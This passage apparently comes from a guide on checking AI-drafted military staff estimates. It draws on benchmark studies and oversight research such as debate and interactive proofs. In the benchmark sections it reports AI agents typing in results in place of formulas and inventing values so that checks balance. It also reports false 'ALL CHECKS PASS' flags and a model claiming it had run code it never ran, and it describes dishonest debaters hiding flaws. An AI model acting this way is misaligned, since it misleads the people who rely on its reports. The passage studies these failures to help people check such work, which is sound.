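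The rule for comparing figures can be too loose or too strict. Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the record is in hours and the rule rounds to whole hours, 3.52 and 3.87 both become 4, and the wrong figure is marked as verified. In the World Bank demonstration, the record for Philippine economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412 percent, the model wrote 5.69, and the exact rule produced a warning. Officers who see such warnings all day may stop reading them. A sensible rule for march times is probably to round to the whole minute, with no tolerance.

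Some of this is already in use or ready to use. The World Bank offers software packages for web pages and for Python. *ScientistOne*, a 2026 system that does research and writes papers about it, checks its own text in a similar way. It tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment's log, and a program compares the two with a 5 percent tolerance. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 matched. At most four of the other twelve were real mismatches, and the rest were mostly numbers the program had misread, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics card. For a march of 232 minutes, a 5 percent tolerance would allow an error of almost 12 minutes, so a staff would need a tighter one.

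### What a verified mark leaves open

A mark means that the number on the screen matches a record. Solatorio says explicitly that a mark doesn't certify the model's reasoning or the truth of the data. If the speed is wrong, the record holds 232 minutes and "3 h 52 min" gets a mark, although the column will need nearly seven hours. If the program leaves out the gaps, the record holds 207 minutes and "3 h 27 min" gets a mark too.

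The published method covers single values that the model takes from a data source. Solatorio leaves calculated values, such as ratios and totals, to future work. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, also checks the calculation. In its example, (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34, the four inputs come directly from data tools. Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, confirms the result. An auditor can repeat the check later without the language model. This would rule out arithmetic errors and made-up inputs, but the checker would still confirm that 180 + 15 + 12 = 207, because the proof does not cover the gaps.

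The words around a number can also be wrong. Suppose the draft reads "the first vehicle arrives at 2352". The time agrees with its record, but the record is for the last vehicle. Zhu and colleagues call this mistake "right number, wrong account". When they asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of a games company the Point72 investment group held, it answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Depending on the model, between 67.5 and 81.8 percent of the claims that failed any of their checks were mistakes of this type.

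Zhu and colleagues catch these errors by checking the claim's entity, quantity, period, unit and scope (one firm or the whole group) as well as its number. They could do this because they had already worked out what each number in their filings referred to. A staff has no such answer key for tonight's march, but it can make the comparison easier for a person. PCN records already name the quantity and the entity, and the display can show them when the reader points at a number. An officer who sees "last vehicle" beside a sentence about the first one has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch.

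Another weakness, which Solatorio acknowledges, is that the design depends on the model to add the tags. If the model leaves many numbers untagged, the checker can't tell correct figures from invented ones without looking up each one.

### A workbook that someone can check

An officer who doesn't read Python can probably follow a spreadsheet, and the column's calculation fits easily into one. A spreadsheet can hide a mistake well, however, because each cell shows a result and keeps the formula out of sight. One cell could hold the entire calculation:

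`=90/30*60+15+120/20/30*60+25`

It gives 232, which is correct, but it is very hard to check because the reader has to guess what each number stands for. The speed appears twice, so an officer who changes the first 30 to 24 and misses the second gets 4 h 37 min instead of 4 h 40 min. The 25 is hard-coded, meaning typed in where a formula should be, so it will still be 25 if the staff divides the column into eight groups, when it should be 35.

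ICAEW's *20 principles for good spreadsheet practice* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, would rule out most of this. It tells designers to enter each input once, to keep the inputs together, and to put fixed values in cells of their own instead of inside formulas. It also advises spreading a complex calculation over several cells. The Department for Education's *Workbook, worksheets and formula design*, a UK government standard, separates whole sheets in the same spirit, with one type for checks and version control, one for inputs, one for workings and one for results. In the column's workbook, the speed would then be in one cell on the input sheet, the 12 and the 25 minutes would each have a cell in the workings, and the final formula could be:

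`=Travel_min+Halt_min+Passing_min`

Names like these let the reader see what a formula adds up, and they also help the model. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, programs with meaningful names solved 71.8 percent of the school problems. The figure fell to 59.0 percent with single-letter names and rose to 69.0 percent when comments explained the letters.

A figure's unit belongs in its name or in the next cell. The 1997 manual allows speeds in kilometres or miles per hour, so a bare "30" could mean 30 km/h or about 48 km/h. In American filings of the kind used in Zhu and colleagues' test, investment managers reported their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since, so the same digits can mean amounts a thousand times apart.

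Hard-coded results are a particular danger when a model fills in the workbook, because it can type 232 into the total cell as easily as it can write the formula. Only benchmark tests can show how often models do this, but a checker can test a single workbook quickly. ICAEW suggests changing an input to see whether the output moves as expected, and trying extreme or impossible values. The officer doesn't have to read the formulas to do this, but does need to know how the total should change. Having one group instead of six should cut the column's total by 25 minutes, from 3 h 52 min to 3 h 27 min. Changing only the speed, to 24 km/h, should raise it from 3 h 52 min to 4 h 40 min. If the total stays at 3 h 52 min after either change, it is hard-coded.

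The workbook can also include checks on its own figures. ICAEW's example is that total sales should be the same whether the sheet adds them up by region or by product. For the column, the vehicles in the six groups should add up to 120, and the last time in a table of arrivals by group should match the result of the main formula. Each group of 20 vehicles takes 2 minutes to pass, and the next group starts arriving 5 minutes after that. The first group arrives from 2315 to 2317, the second from 2322 to 2324, and the sixth from 2350 to 2352. If the main formula left out the gaps, it would give 2327, which would not match the table.

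That works only if the table does not repeat the formula's mistake. A model that overlooked the gaps in the formula may overlook them again in the table, so that the last group would also arrive at 2327. ICAEW recommends that another person review the workbook, because people find few of the errors in their own work. The same reasoning suggests that an officer should do the check, or at least a program that the staff has already tested. An officer who uses the formula in *Movement*, which adds minutes for a long column, gets 3 h 57 min, but so does a workbook that wrongly counts six gaps instead of five. The reviewer should therefore compare the steps as well as the totals.

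## What theory predicts about checking in small pieces

An officer can have a claim list, an assumption register and a tidy workbook and still approve the draft without opening any of them. Checking takes time, and most drafts will turn out to be right. A simple rule describes when the effort is worthwhile. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance, in the checker's opinion, that the draft contains an error, and *d* is the chance that the check would find it. *L* is the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

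### Cheaper checks and tidier drafts

Suppose an officer believes that the column draft has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Ten minutes of checking would find an error 60 percent of the time, and a missed error would cost the staff five hours, or 300 minutes, to put right. Rewriting the draft as a claim list cuts the check to six minutes. The figures are invented:

| Draft | Believed chance of error | Expected saving from checking | Cost of the check |
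|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 10% | 0.10 × 0.6 × 300 = 18 min | 10 min |
| Claim list, same opinion of the draft | 10% | 18 min | 6 min |
| Claim list, better opinion of the draft | 3% | 0.03 × 0.6 × 300 = 5.4 min | 6 min |

The officer checks in the first two cases but not in the third, although checking now takes less effort and the draft is as likely to be wrong as before.

The theory predicts two opposite effects. If a check takes ten minutes, it is worthwhile only when the officer thinks the chance of error is above 5.6 percent. If it takes six minutes, the threshold is 3.3 percent, so officers with mild doubts will start to check. But numbered claims and official sources may make the draft look more reliable, and officers whose estimate of the chance of error falls below 3.3 percent will stop checking. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

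The model shows two other ways a design can fail. First, if the check can't find the kind of error in the draft, as when an officer re-adds figures that leave out a bridge, *d* is zero and the check isn't worthwhile however much time the design saves. Second, *L* is the loss as the checker sees it. Five hours of staff work is a small loss next to a column stranded at a river, so an officer who will bear only the first loss has less reason to check than the commander would like.

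Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the same trade-off in words. They argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, whereas earlier researchers had often attributed over-reliance to mental bias. They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

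On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following a coloured line was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and helped no more than giving no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people gave up more pay to have the highlighted route on a medium maze than on an easy one.

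These results support the parts of the rule that concern *c* and *L*. They don't show whether a tidier output lowers *p*, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback during the main task. The mazes also made *d* unusually high, since anyone who followed the line to a wall knew the suggestion was wrong. A staff estimate that uses a daylight speed in a night-time calculation has no such obvious sign of error.

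### What an explanation has to show

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. It compares a maze with a suggested path highlighted to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no linked points match may take very long, but checking a finished colouring only means looking at each link.

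To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five tasks where it did, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they performed just as well without the explanations. Because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the studies had come out, these results illustrate their argument better than they test it.

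Their distinction separates good supporting material from bad in a staff estimate. A link to the 1600 vehicle return lets an officer verify that the column has 120 vehicles. A paragraph explaining that 30 km/h is a prudent speed for a well-drilled unit sounds reasonable but doesn't help the officer check the speed. It may also do harm, because some of the studies Fok and Weld review found that the mere presence of an explanation raised trust. That would lower the believed *p* without changing *c*.

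They also show how an explanation can support the wrong claim. Suppose the question is which of three exits is nearest. A highlighted route to one exit shows that a person can reach it, but the checker needs the shortest route to all three to confirm that it is nearest. An estimate that recommends one course of action has the same problem if the claim list covers only that course. Each claim may be correct, but the officer still can't tell whether another plan would need less fuel.

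### Several small checks against one large one

An officer who decides to check a draft must then choose whether to review it whole or in pieces. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how much a person can conclude from a series of small checks. They start from the interactive proof, a computer science concept in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. They replace the classical verifier, a program that makes no mistakes, with a person who may make some.

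A review runs as follows:

1. The model supplies a claim, which stays fixed throughout.
2. The person chooses a check, and the model supplies the details needed for it.
3. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows by a set factor.
4. The person accepts once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects if the time runs out first.

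Three probabilities determine how reliable this is. Let *q* be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. Let *r* be the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly, and *a* the smallest chance that the model supplies usable details for a true claim. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about mistakes: a botched check always lets a false claim through and always sinks a true one. After *n* checks, then,

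- the chance of accepting a false claim is at most (1 − *r*(1 − *q*))ⁿ
- the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (*a* × *r*)ⁿ

The first limit holds however the model adapts its answers. Both figures shrink with every added check, so a longer review protects better against false claims but also rejects more true ones. If a staff sets a target for each figure, some reviews will be too short to keep out enough false claims, others will be so long that they reject too many true ones, and sometimes no length will meet both targets.

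Their main example is a claim that a table of 20 by 20 numbers is the product of two others. The large check is to multiply the two tables and compare. The small one, which the mathematician Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, is to multiply all three tables by a random string of zeros and ones, which takes far less arithmetic, and see whether the results agree. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues want to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones:

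| | One full multiplication | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of doing each check correctly | 93.8% | about 99% |
| False claims accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True claims accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication would be perfect if the checker made no mistakes, but people make slips in long calculations, so its guarantee misses the first target. Five small checks meet both targets. Four would let through up to 6.5 percent of false claims, and with six the guarantee for true claims falls below 90 percent.

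The advantage depends on the top row, which Zhang and colleagues assumed. If they halve the mental load they assign to the full multiplication, it also meets both targets, and the small checks have no advantage. Nobody has measured these probabilities with people. In the paper's simulations, one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the threshold. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15 percent of a stronger model's wrong first answers and 67 percent of the right ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that it lacked the knowledge to check the harder material, and splitting an estimate into pieces won't help an officer who has the same problem.

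### Sampling a list

Freivalds's test works so well because each small check involves every number in the table, whereas looking up one line of an estimate checks only that line. Suppose an estimate has 20 lines, one of them is wrong, and the officer checks lines at random, with repeats allowed. Each draw misses the bad line 19 times in 20, so the chance of having missed it after *n* draws is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at 59 draws. An officer who checks all 20 lines does about a third of that work and, barring slips, is certain to find the error. Even if the officer samples without repeats, the chance of having missed the error is still 5 percent after 19 lines.

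The same thing happens in Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference timetable, which has to satisfy 100 requirements such as never putting one speaker in two rooms at once. If the organiser picks requirements at random and compares entries correctly 90 percent of the time, the timetable must pass 332 checks in a row to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5 percent. The organiser can also follow up suspicious entries, but the model doesn't count those checks as lowering the risk, because nobody can say beforehand how often a hunch will find a conflict. If only one check in five is random, the total rises to 1,663.

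Random sampling works better when errors are common. If five of the 20 lines were wrong, checking nine different lines chosen at random would be enough to bring the chance of missing all five errors below 5 percent. A headquarters could therefore sample lines across a month of drafts to learn roughly how often its model makes errors, but it couldn't clear an individual estimate that way.

### Combining the verdicts

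Checking every line brings back the problem of false alarms. If a checker wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct lines, and the staff rejects any estimate with an objection, a sound 20-line estimate passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The staff therefore rejects 64 percent of such estimates. For the staff to reject only 5 percent of them, the checker could wrongly object to at most about one correct line in 390. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent. If false alarms clustered in a few estimates, the staff would reject fewer sound ones.

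False alarms can also make checking look better than it is. Suppose one of the 20 lines is wrong and the checker recognises it 60 percent of the time. Out of every 100 such estimates, the staff will reject 60 because the checker found the error, and another 25 because the checker missed it but objected to a correct line. A study that counted only rejected estimates would report a detection rate of 85 percent instead of 60 percent.

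A second checker can review each line that the first one flags. If each checker independently flags 5 percent of sound lines by mistake, the staff rejects only about 5 percent of sound 20-line estimates. But both checkers must now recognise a real error, and if each has a 60 percent chance of doing so, the chance that both do is only 36 percent. Opening the source for every line the first checker flags is probably better, and leads on average to one needless look-up per sound estimate.

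The research organisation Ought (2020) tried step-by-step judging with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from supporting statements, each backed by quotations, and a second expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw one step, without the rest of the review, and estimated how likely it was to be right. An argument counted as valid only if every step passed.

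The researchers tested 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each in the fullest version and at least four judges for each step. At the best setting, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose that setting after seeing the results, and others did much worse. Under one, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on whether the rule followed the most sceptical judge or a typical one.

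Ought then looked at nine false claims that had passed under a middling setting. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting statements were that the film was political, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could use only quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing. A checker could miss the same kind of gap in the column estimate, between "arrives at 2352" and "feasible with low risk".

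### Arguments with no visible flaw

The judges in those experiments could have found the gap by looking at the right step, but sometimes that is impractical. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) studied debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides and a human judges the point on which they end up disagreeing. The hope was that debaters could lead the judge to the one faulty step in a huge argument. When people played the debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could find.

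They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes nobody knows. A quick test shows that it has factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none by claiming there is no factor below a certain point and none above it. At least one claim is false, but showing which one would mean finding the factors. If the debater splits each range again and again, a judge who checks any one small range will almost certainly find that the claim about it is true.

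The number is only an illustration, and Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust that argument. They worry more about the physics questions in their human debates, where a dishonest debater could keep adding plausible supporting claims, each with an even chance of being false, until the argument rested on so many that some were bound to be wrong. The only way to find the flaw was to go through every claim. Honest arguments also contained dozens of claims, and the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99 percent sure about a single claim.

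A staff estimate can fail in a similar way without any dishonesty. Suppose a plan depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to hold. An officer who checks them one at a time has good reason to approve each one, but the chance that all 20 hold is 36 percent. A conclusion of "low risk" would therefore be wrong, even though each assumption is reasonable.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check completely, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. They also note that experts often know an answer is wrong from experience they can't break into steps. An officer who has led night columns may be sure that 120 vehicles won't cover 90 km in under four hours, but be unable to name the faulty line in the estimate. A checking form that accepts objections only to numbered claims would exclude that officer's best evidence.

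### Giving each step a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that remove most of the reward for hiding a flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then choose a part and state whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until it is simple enough for a human to judge. The prover gets an opening reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with the original claim. After that, it scores only by correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

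Suppose one of 20 parts is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives every part a 95 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and insists that 95 percent is too low, it gains 5 points when the part is true and loses 95 when it is false, which happens one time in 20. On average it gains nothing. The estimator only has to give each part the right probability, whereas the opponent in the older form of debate had to find the false part to win.

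Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average score without vastly more computing power, even when the flaw is hidden. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to each part and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. They measure stability by a number ρ. If each part has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of being wrong. An argument that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies found an effect has a ρ of 4, since a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A chain in which all 20 parts must hold has a ρ of 20, because 20 doubts of 1 percent can add up to 20 percent.

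The rules therefore reject sound arguments that the prover can make only through long, delicate chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such a chain from one with a hidden flaw. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first version of their main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The guarantee also requires few parts at each level. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of parts, which is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion billion for 20.

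The protocol is designed for training AI systems, and the proofs don't cover how well officers estimate probabilities. But an officer can test whether an estimate is stable without any debate, by changing its assumptions as in the column's register. The column can meet the 0200 deadline even with the extra halt and both kinds of wider spacing combined. With a 2355 deadline, any one of these changes would make it late, so approving each line as probably right would not show that the move is feasible.

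## Benchmark tests: which errors remain when software does the arithmetic

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give to many AI systems to compare their results. It shows which errors the systems make, but not whether an officer would catch them. Some of the most detailed tests of calculation come from finance, where analysts, like staff officers, give their figures to people who must check them before making an expensive decision.

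### Building a workbook from nothing

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* with MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks that finance experts wrote from scratch. Each task is a workbook containing instructions, assumptions and a list of questions. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task by itself, has to build the whole calculation and fill in the answers. The longest task would take an analyst with three years' experience about 33 hours. The researchers ran more than 20 agents, which combined eight models with different software, such as coding tools and Excel add-ins.

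The workbooks were graded on 129 criteria. One is accuracy, which requires a correct answer to every question in the task. The other 128 concern whether someone else can read, check and reuse the workbook. For example, formulas should contain no typed-in numbers, and one cell should set the start date for the whole timeline. To pass, a workbook must meet the accuracy criterion and have at most eight violations of the others, with tighter limits on the important ones.

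The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working in the company's Codex tool, passed 16 percent of the tasks, and many agents passed none. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the grading. Experts who graded 12 of the workbooks found that it had missed 11 percent of the real violations and rarely flagged sound work, so the true pass rate is probably below 16 percent.

Some of the criteria, such as right-aligned numbers, would matter little to a staff. Accuracy matters more, and the best accuracy result was 59 percent on tasks of medium difficulty or harder and 45 percent on the hardest group. These tasks require much larger calculations than a road march does. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks, and most agents got all or nearly all the answers right, even on hard tasks, when the task used a standard method such as bond pricing. So a model given the Army's march formulas will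 probably apply them correctly.

### Where the wrong answers came from

Poeltl and colleagues sorted the attempts with wrong answers by cause. The last column of the table below gives an invented equivalent of each error for the example with 120 vehicles.

| Cause | Share | Example from the tests | Equivalent in the column estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month | Comparing the first vehicle's arrival with a deadline for the last |
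| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a credit line lies unused | Using a daylight speed at night |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank | Showing an error code where the arrival time should be |
| Faulty implementation | 11% | Counting 45 loan payments instead of 46 | Counting six gaps between six groups |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% | Accepting a column 60 km long |

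None of these is an addition error. The stronger agents also made few mistakes building the workbook. Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, 85 percent of the wrong attempts came from misreading or poor judgement and 13 percent from faulty building or delivery. Among the eight agents that used other models, the shares were 52 and 47 percent. Software has removed the arithmetic errors and better models are removing the formula errors, so most of the remaining errors are in how the agent understood the question.

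One task asked agents to build a day-by-day financial model of a company over ten years and answer 130 questions. Only one agent answered them all correctly. Seven agents misread the same question, which asked how much cash had moved through the company's share capital. The answer was 26.4 million, but they gave the account's balance, 933.6 million. Zhu and colleagues call this mistake "right number, wrong account". Asking a second model might not have exposed it, since seven agents made the same mistake.

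The column estimate can go wrong in the same way. If brigade wants the last vehicle in by 2330 and the model treats that as the deadline for the first, the program compares the first vehicle's arrival at 2315 with 2330 and reports 15 minutes to spare. The last vehicle arrives at 2352, 22 minutes late. The officer can catch this by comparing the order with the model's reading of it, provided the reading is written down, as it is in claim 4 of the column's list ("The last vehicle must arrive by 0200"). The claim list helps the checker more here than the spreadsheet does, because every formula in the spreadsheet is correct.

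Staff work may well produce more misreadings than these tests did, because the task writers revised their instructions repeatedly to remove ambiguity, and orders written in a hurry don't get that revision. The tests also supplied the assumptions, so they don't show what happens when a vehicle return is out of date.

### Signs of care that prove little

A workbook can contain the right answers and still be useless to a checker. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found in *MBABench* that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to type in results instead of formulas. The numbers were usually correct, so the agents had probably calculated them somewhere else. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude pasted in whole columns of results. Changing an input, as ICAEW suggests, would expose such results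 because they would not update.

A wrong formula can also produce a right answer. In one Claude workbook, a formula meant to add up four quarters of a company's results covered the wrong four, but the quarters were so similar that the total was still correct. Comparing the total with a known correct answer would not have revealed the error, which would have appeared only when the figures changed.

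*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) reports more worrying cases. Agents were given 25 financial modelling tasks, and experts graded ten of them by hand. The experts' own workbooks averaged 77 percent, against 71 percent for GPT-5.4 and 62 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents took about an hour per task, while the people took 18 hours. The graders thought that six of Opus's ten workbooks would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the experts'.

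The agents' faults included replacing formulas with fixed values and building checks that could not catch errors. A company's assets must equal its debts plus the owners' share, and analysts rely on this balance to find mistakes. The agents often made the two sides equal by entering implausible, invented values. In the column's workbook, this would be like typing "2352" as the last entry in the table of arrivals so that it matched the result of the main formula. One agent's workbook contained about 88 hidden rows, unlabelled and in white type, that reproduced a single built-in Excel function.

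By October, such crude faults had become less common. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents usually delivered working formulas, rarely hid anything, and nearly always included a sheet of checks with an overall pass-or-fail flag. The checks were the weak part, because most compared the workbook only with itself. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average.

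The flags could also be wrong. Some workbooks counted the checks that showed "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. But a check that breaks shows an error code such as `#VALUE!`, which the formula doesn't count, so the flag stays at "OK". The researchers found this kind of false all-clear in dozens of workbooks from several agents. One workbook by Claude Opus 5 had 18 broken check formulas. The repair is to count passes instead. If the column's workbook has three checks in cells D2 to D4, the flag could be:

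`=IF(COUNTIF(D2:D4,"PASS")=3,"OK","FAIL")`

A broken check then turns the flag to "FAIL", but this doesn't improve the checks themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 did more than most by testing its main results against outside ranges, though it sometimes derived those ranges from the workbook's own inputs. For the marching column, a useful outside figure would be how long the unit's last few night marches took.

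Accuracy didn't guarantee a workbook that was easy to check. Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork was the only agent that answered all 130 questions on the ten-year task, but it failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. On another task, the same agent got the right answers but used nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells.

### Calculations that never ran

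A model's output may also describe a calculation that was never carried out. In 2025 Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model produced false claims that it had run code. This is worse for a checker than an ordinary wrong figure, because the mention of a program makes the figure look reliable.

The October 2026 tests contain a milder version of the same fault. Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol often labelled sheets "rounded to $0.01" when the cells only displayed two decimals and the formulas did no rounding. In one workbook, none of the 12,483 formulas under such a label rounded anything. Other agents, including those using Opus 5, correctly described the same figures as "shown to" two decimals. In the Excel add-in, however, Opus 5 often entered the overall result of the checks as plain text or in a fixed green. One summary read "ALL CHECKS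 PASS" although the debt calculation contained error codes.

A false label about rounding is seldom dangerous, since the difference is less than a cent, but a false "ALL CHECKS PASS" is dangerous because an officer may read it and stop checking. These labels show that a workbook full of correct calculations can still contain a false sentence about a calculation, though they aren't evidence that current models still invent whole program runs.

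### Finding the inputs

Before a program can calculate anything, someone has to find the right figures. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested this in *GDP.xlsx* with 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a complete workbook or data file. The agents could use spreadsheet tools for up to an hour, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion for its task, with about 11 criteria per task on average. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed on 38.3 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 on 30.3 percent, and the median system on 19.3 percent. The professionals based their requests on work that AI models had already failed to do for them, so the scores are low partly by design and don't predict how often a model will fail on ordinary requests.

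The researchers also looked closely at four failed answers, and each had left out evidence that was in the file:

- Asked for rental agreements that met either of two conditions, one model listed six of the nine. All six were correct. The other three were on a different sheet.
- Asked for the codes that mark housebound patients, a model gave three of the eight, again without a wrong one among them.
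- A model looking for an equipment cabinet named the wrong one, because the right one was labelled only in a diagram that somebody had pasted into the workbook.
- A model recommended two products as ready and stated that the workbook didn't say who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet did say, and it showed that only one of the products was cleared.

As with the trucks' return fuel, checking the first two answers line by line would not have revealed the gaps. The last answer includes the sentence "The route file records no restrictions", which is a kind of statement that deserves particular suspicion in a staff estimate. It may mean that there are no restrictions, or that the model didn't open the sheet with the bridge on it. A claim list has no source to cite for the absence of a restriction, so the officer could instead ask for a list of the sheets the model opened and compare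 it with the sheets in the file.

Results like these go out of date quickly. *DAYJOB* is a set of longer assignments from Surge AI, the company where Garre and colleagues work. On its finance test, Opus 5 scored 23.8 percent and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 42.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.5 percent and Sonnet 5.5 scored 40.5 percent. Poeltl and colleagues tested Opus 5 but neither of the newer models, so their 16 percent is probably already out of date. Progress has been slower on finding evidence in workbooks, where Sonnet 5 scored 16.9 percent and Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.1 percent. The lowest top score on Surge AI's leaderboards is in tax, where agents must identify issues that the client may have overlooked and the best model passed 10.8 percent of its attempts.

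### What splitting a text does to the verdicts

Researchers have also tested whether splitting a text into claims helps software judge it. In an early test, *MiniCheck* (2024) compared verdicts on whole claims with verdicts on their parts, counting a claim as supported only if every part was. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, helped some smaller checking models and hurt others, and cost two to four times as much.

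Hu and colleagues examined such mixed results in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024). *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites their finding that splitting claims aggressively can remove context and add noise. The outcome depends on how a system splits a claim and how it attaches evidence to each part, according to the summary by Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026).

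Akhter and colleagues tested the second factor directly. They took 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news, split them into 1,169 parts, and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles that settled each part. Splitting significantly improved a language model's verdicts on the rumours when each part appeared next to its own evidence. It gave no improvement, and often made the verdicts worse, when the same full set of evidence was repeated after every part. Splitting with repeated evidence also failed to help on two other collections of claims, one about COVID-19.

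In a headquarters, linking every claim to the unit's entire standing procedures would be like the repeated evidence, while linking a claim to the line that gives the night speed would be like the matched evidence. Somebody has to make that match. In the experiment, people did it by hand, and in the best-case version they also supplied the correct verdict on each part. When a model supplied the verdicts, wrongly marking a part "true" or "false" did more damage to the final verdict than cautiously leaving it undecided. Software that checks an estimate should therefore be able to answer "can't tell".

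Models also make mistakes when they split text into separate claims. *VetScore* (2026), a method for grading answers to veterinary questions, included a hand check of 120 passages that a model had split, and 11 had faults. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, three were not fully split, two contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one produced uninformative claims. Correcting them barely changed the scores, but even rare faults add up over a whole draft. If each sentence had the same 9 percent chance of a fault, about three in ten drafts as short as the column's four-sentence paragraph would contain at least one. Most would be harmless, but a shift from "can reach 30 km/h" to "drives at 30 km/h" would not be.

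Asking the model to repair its own splits doesn't reliably remove compound claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows that a model can create new ones while it breaks up the old ones. A repair program that follows fixed rules never adds any, provided it parses the sentences correctly.

Splitting claims too little is also a problem. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a checker tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, a checker might accept "six groups with five-minute gaps and one halt" when the procedures confirm only the gaps. The right size also depends on the checker, since *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checking models did not do best on pieces of the size the splitting program produced.

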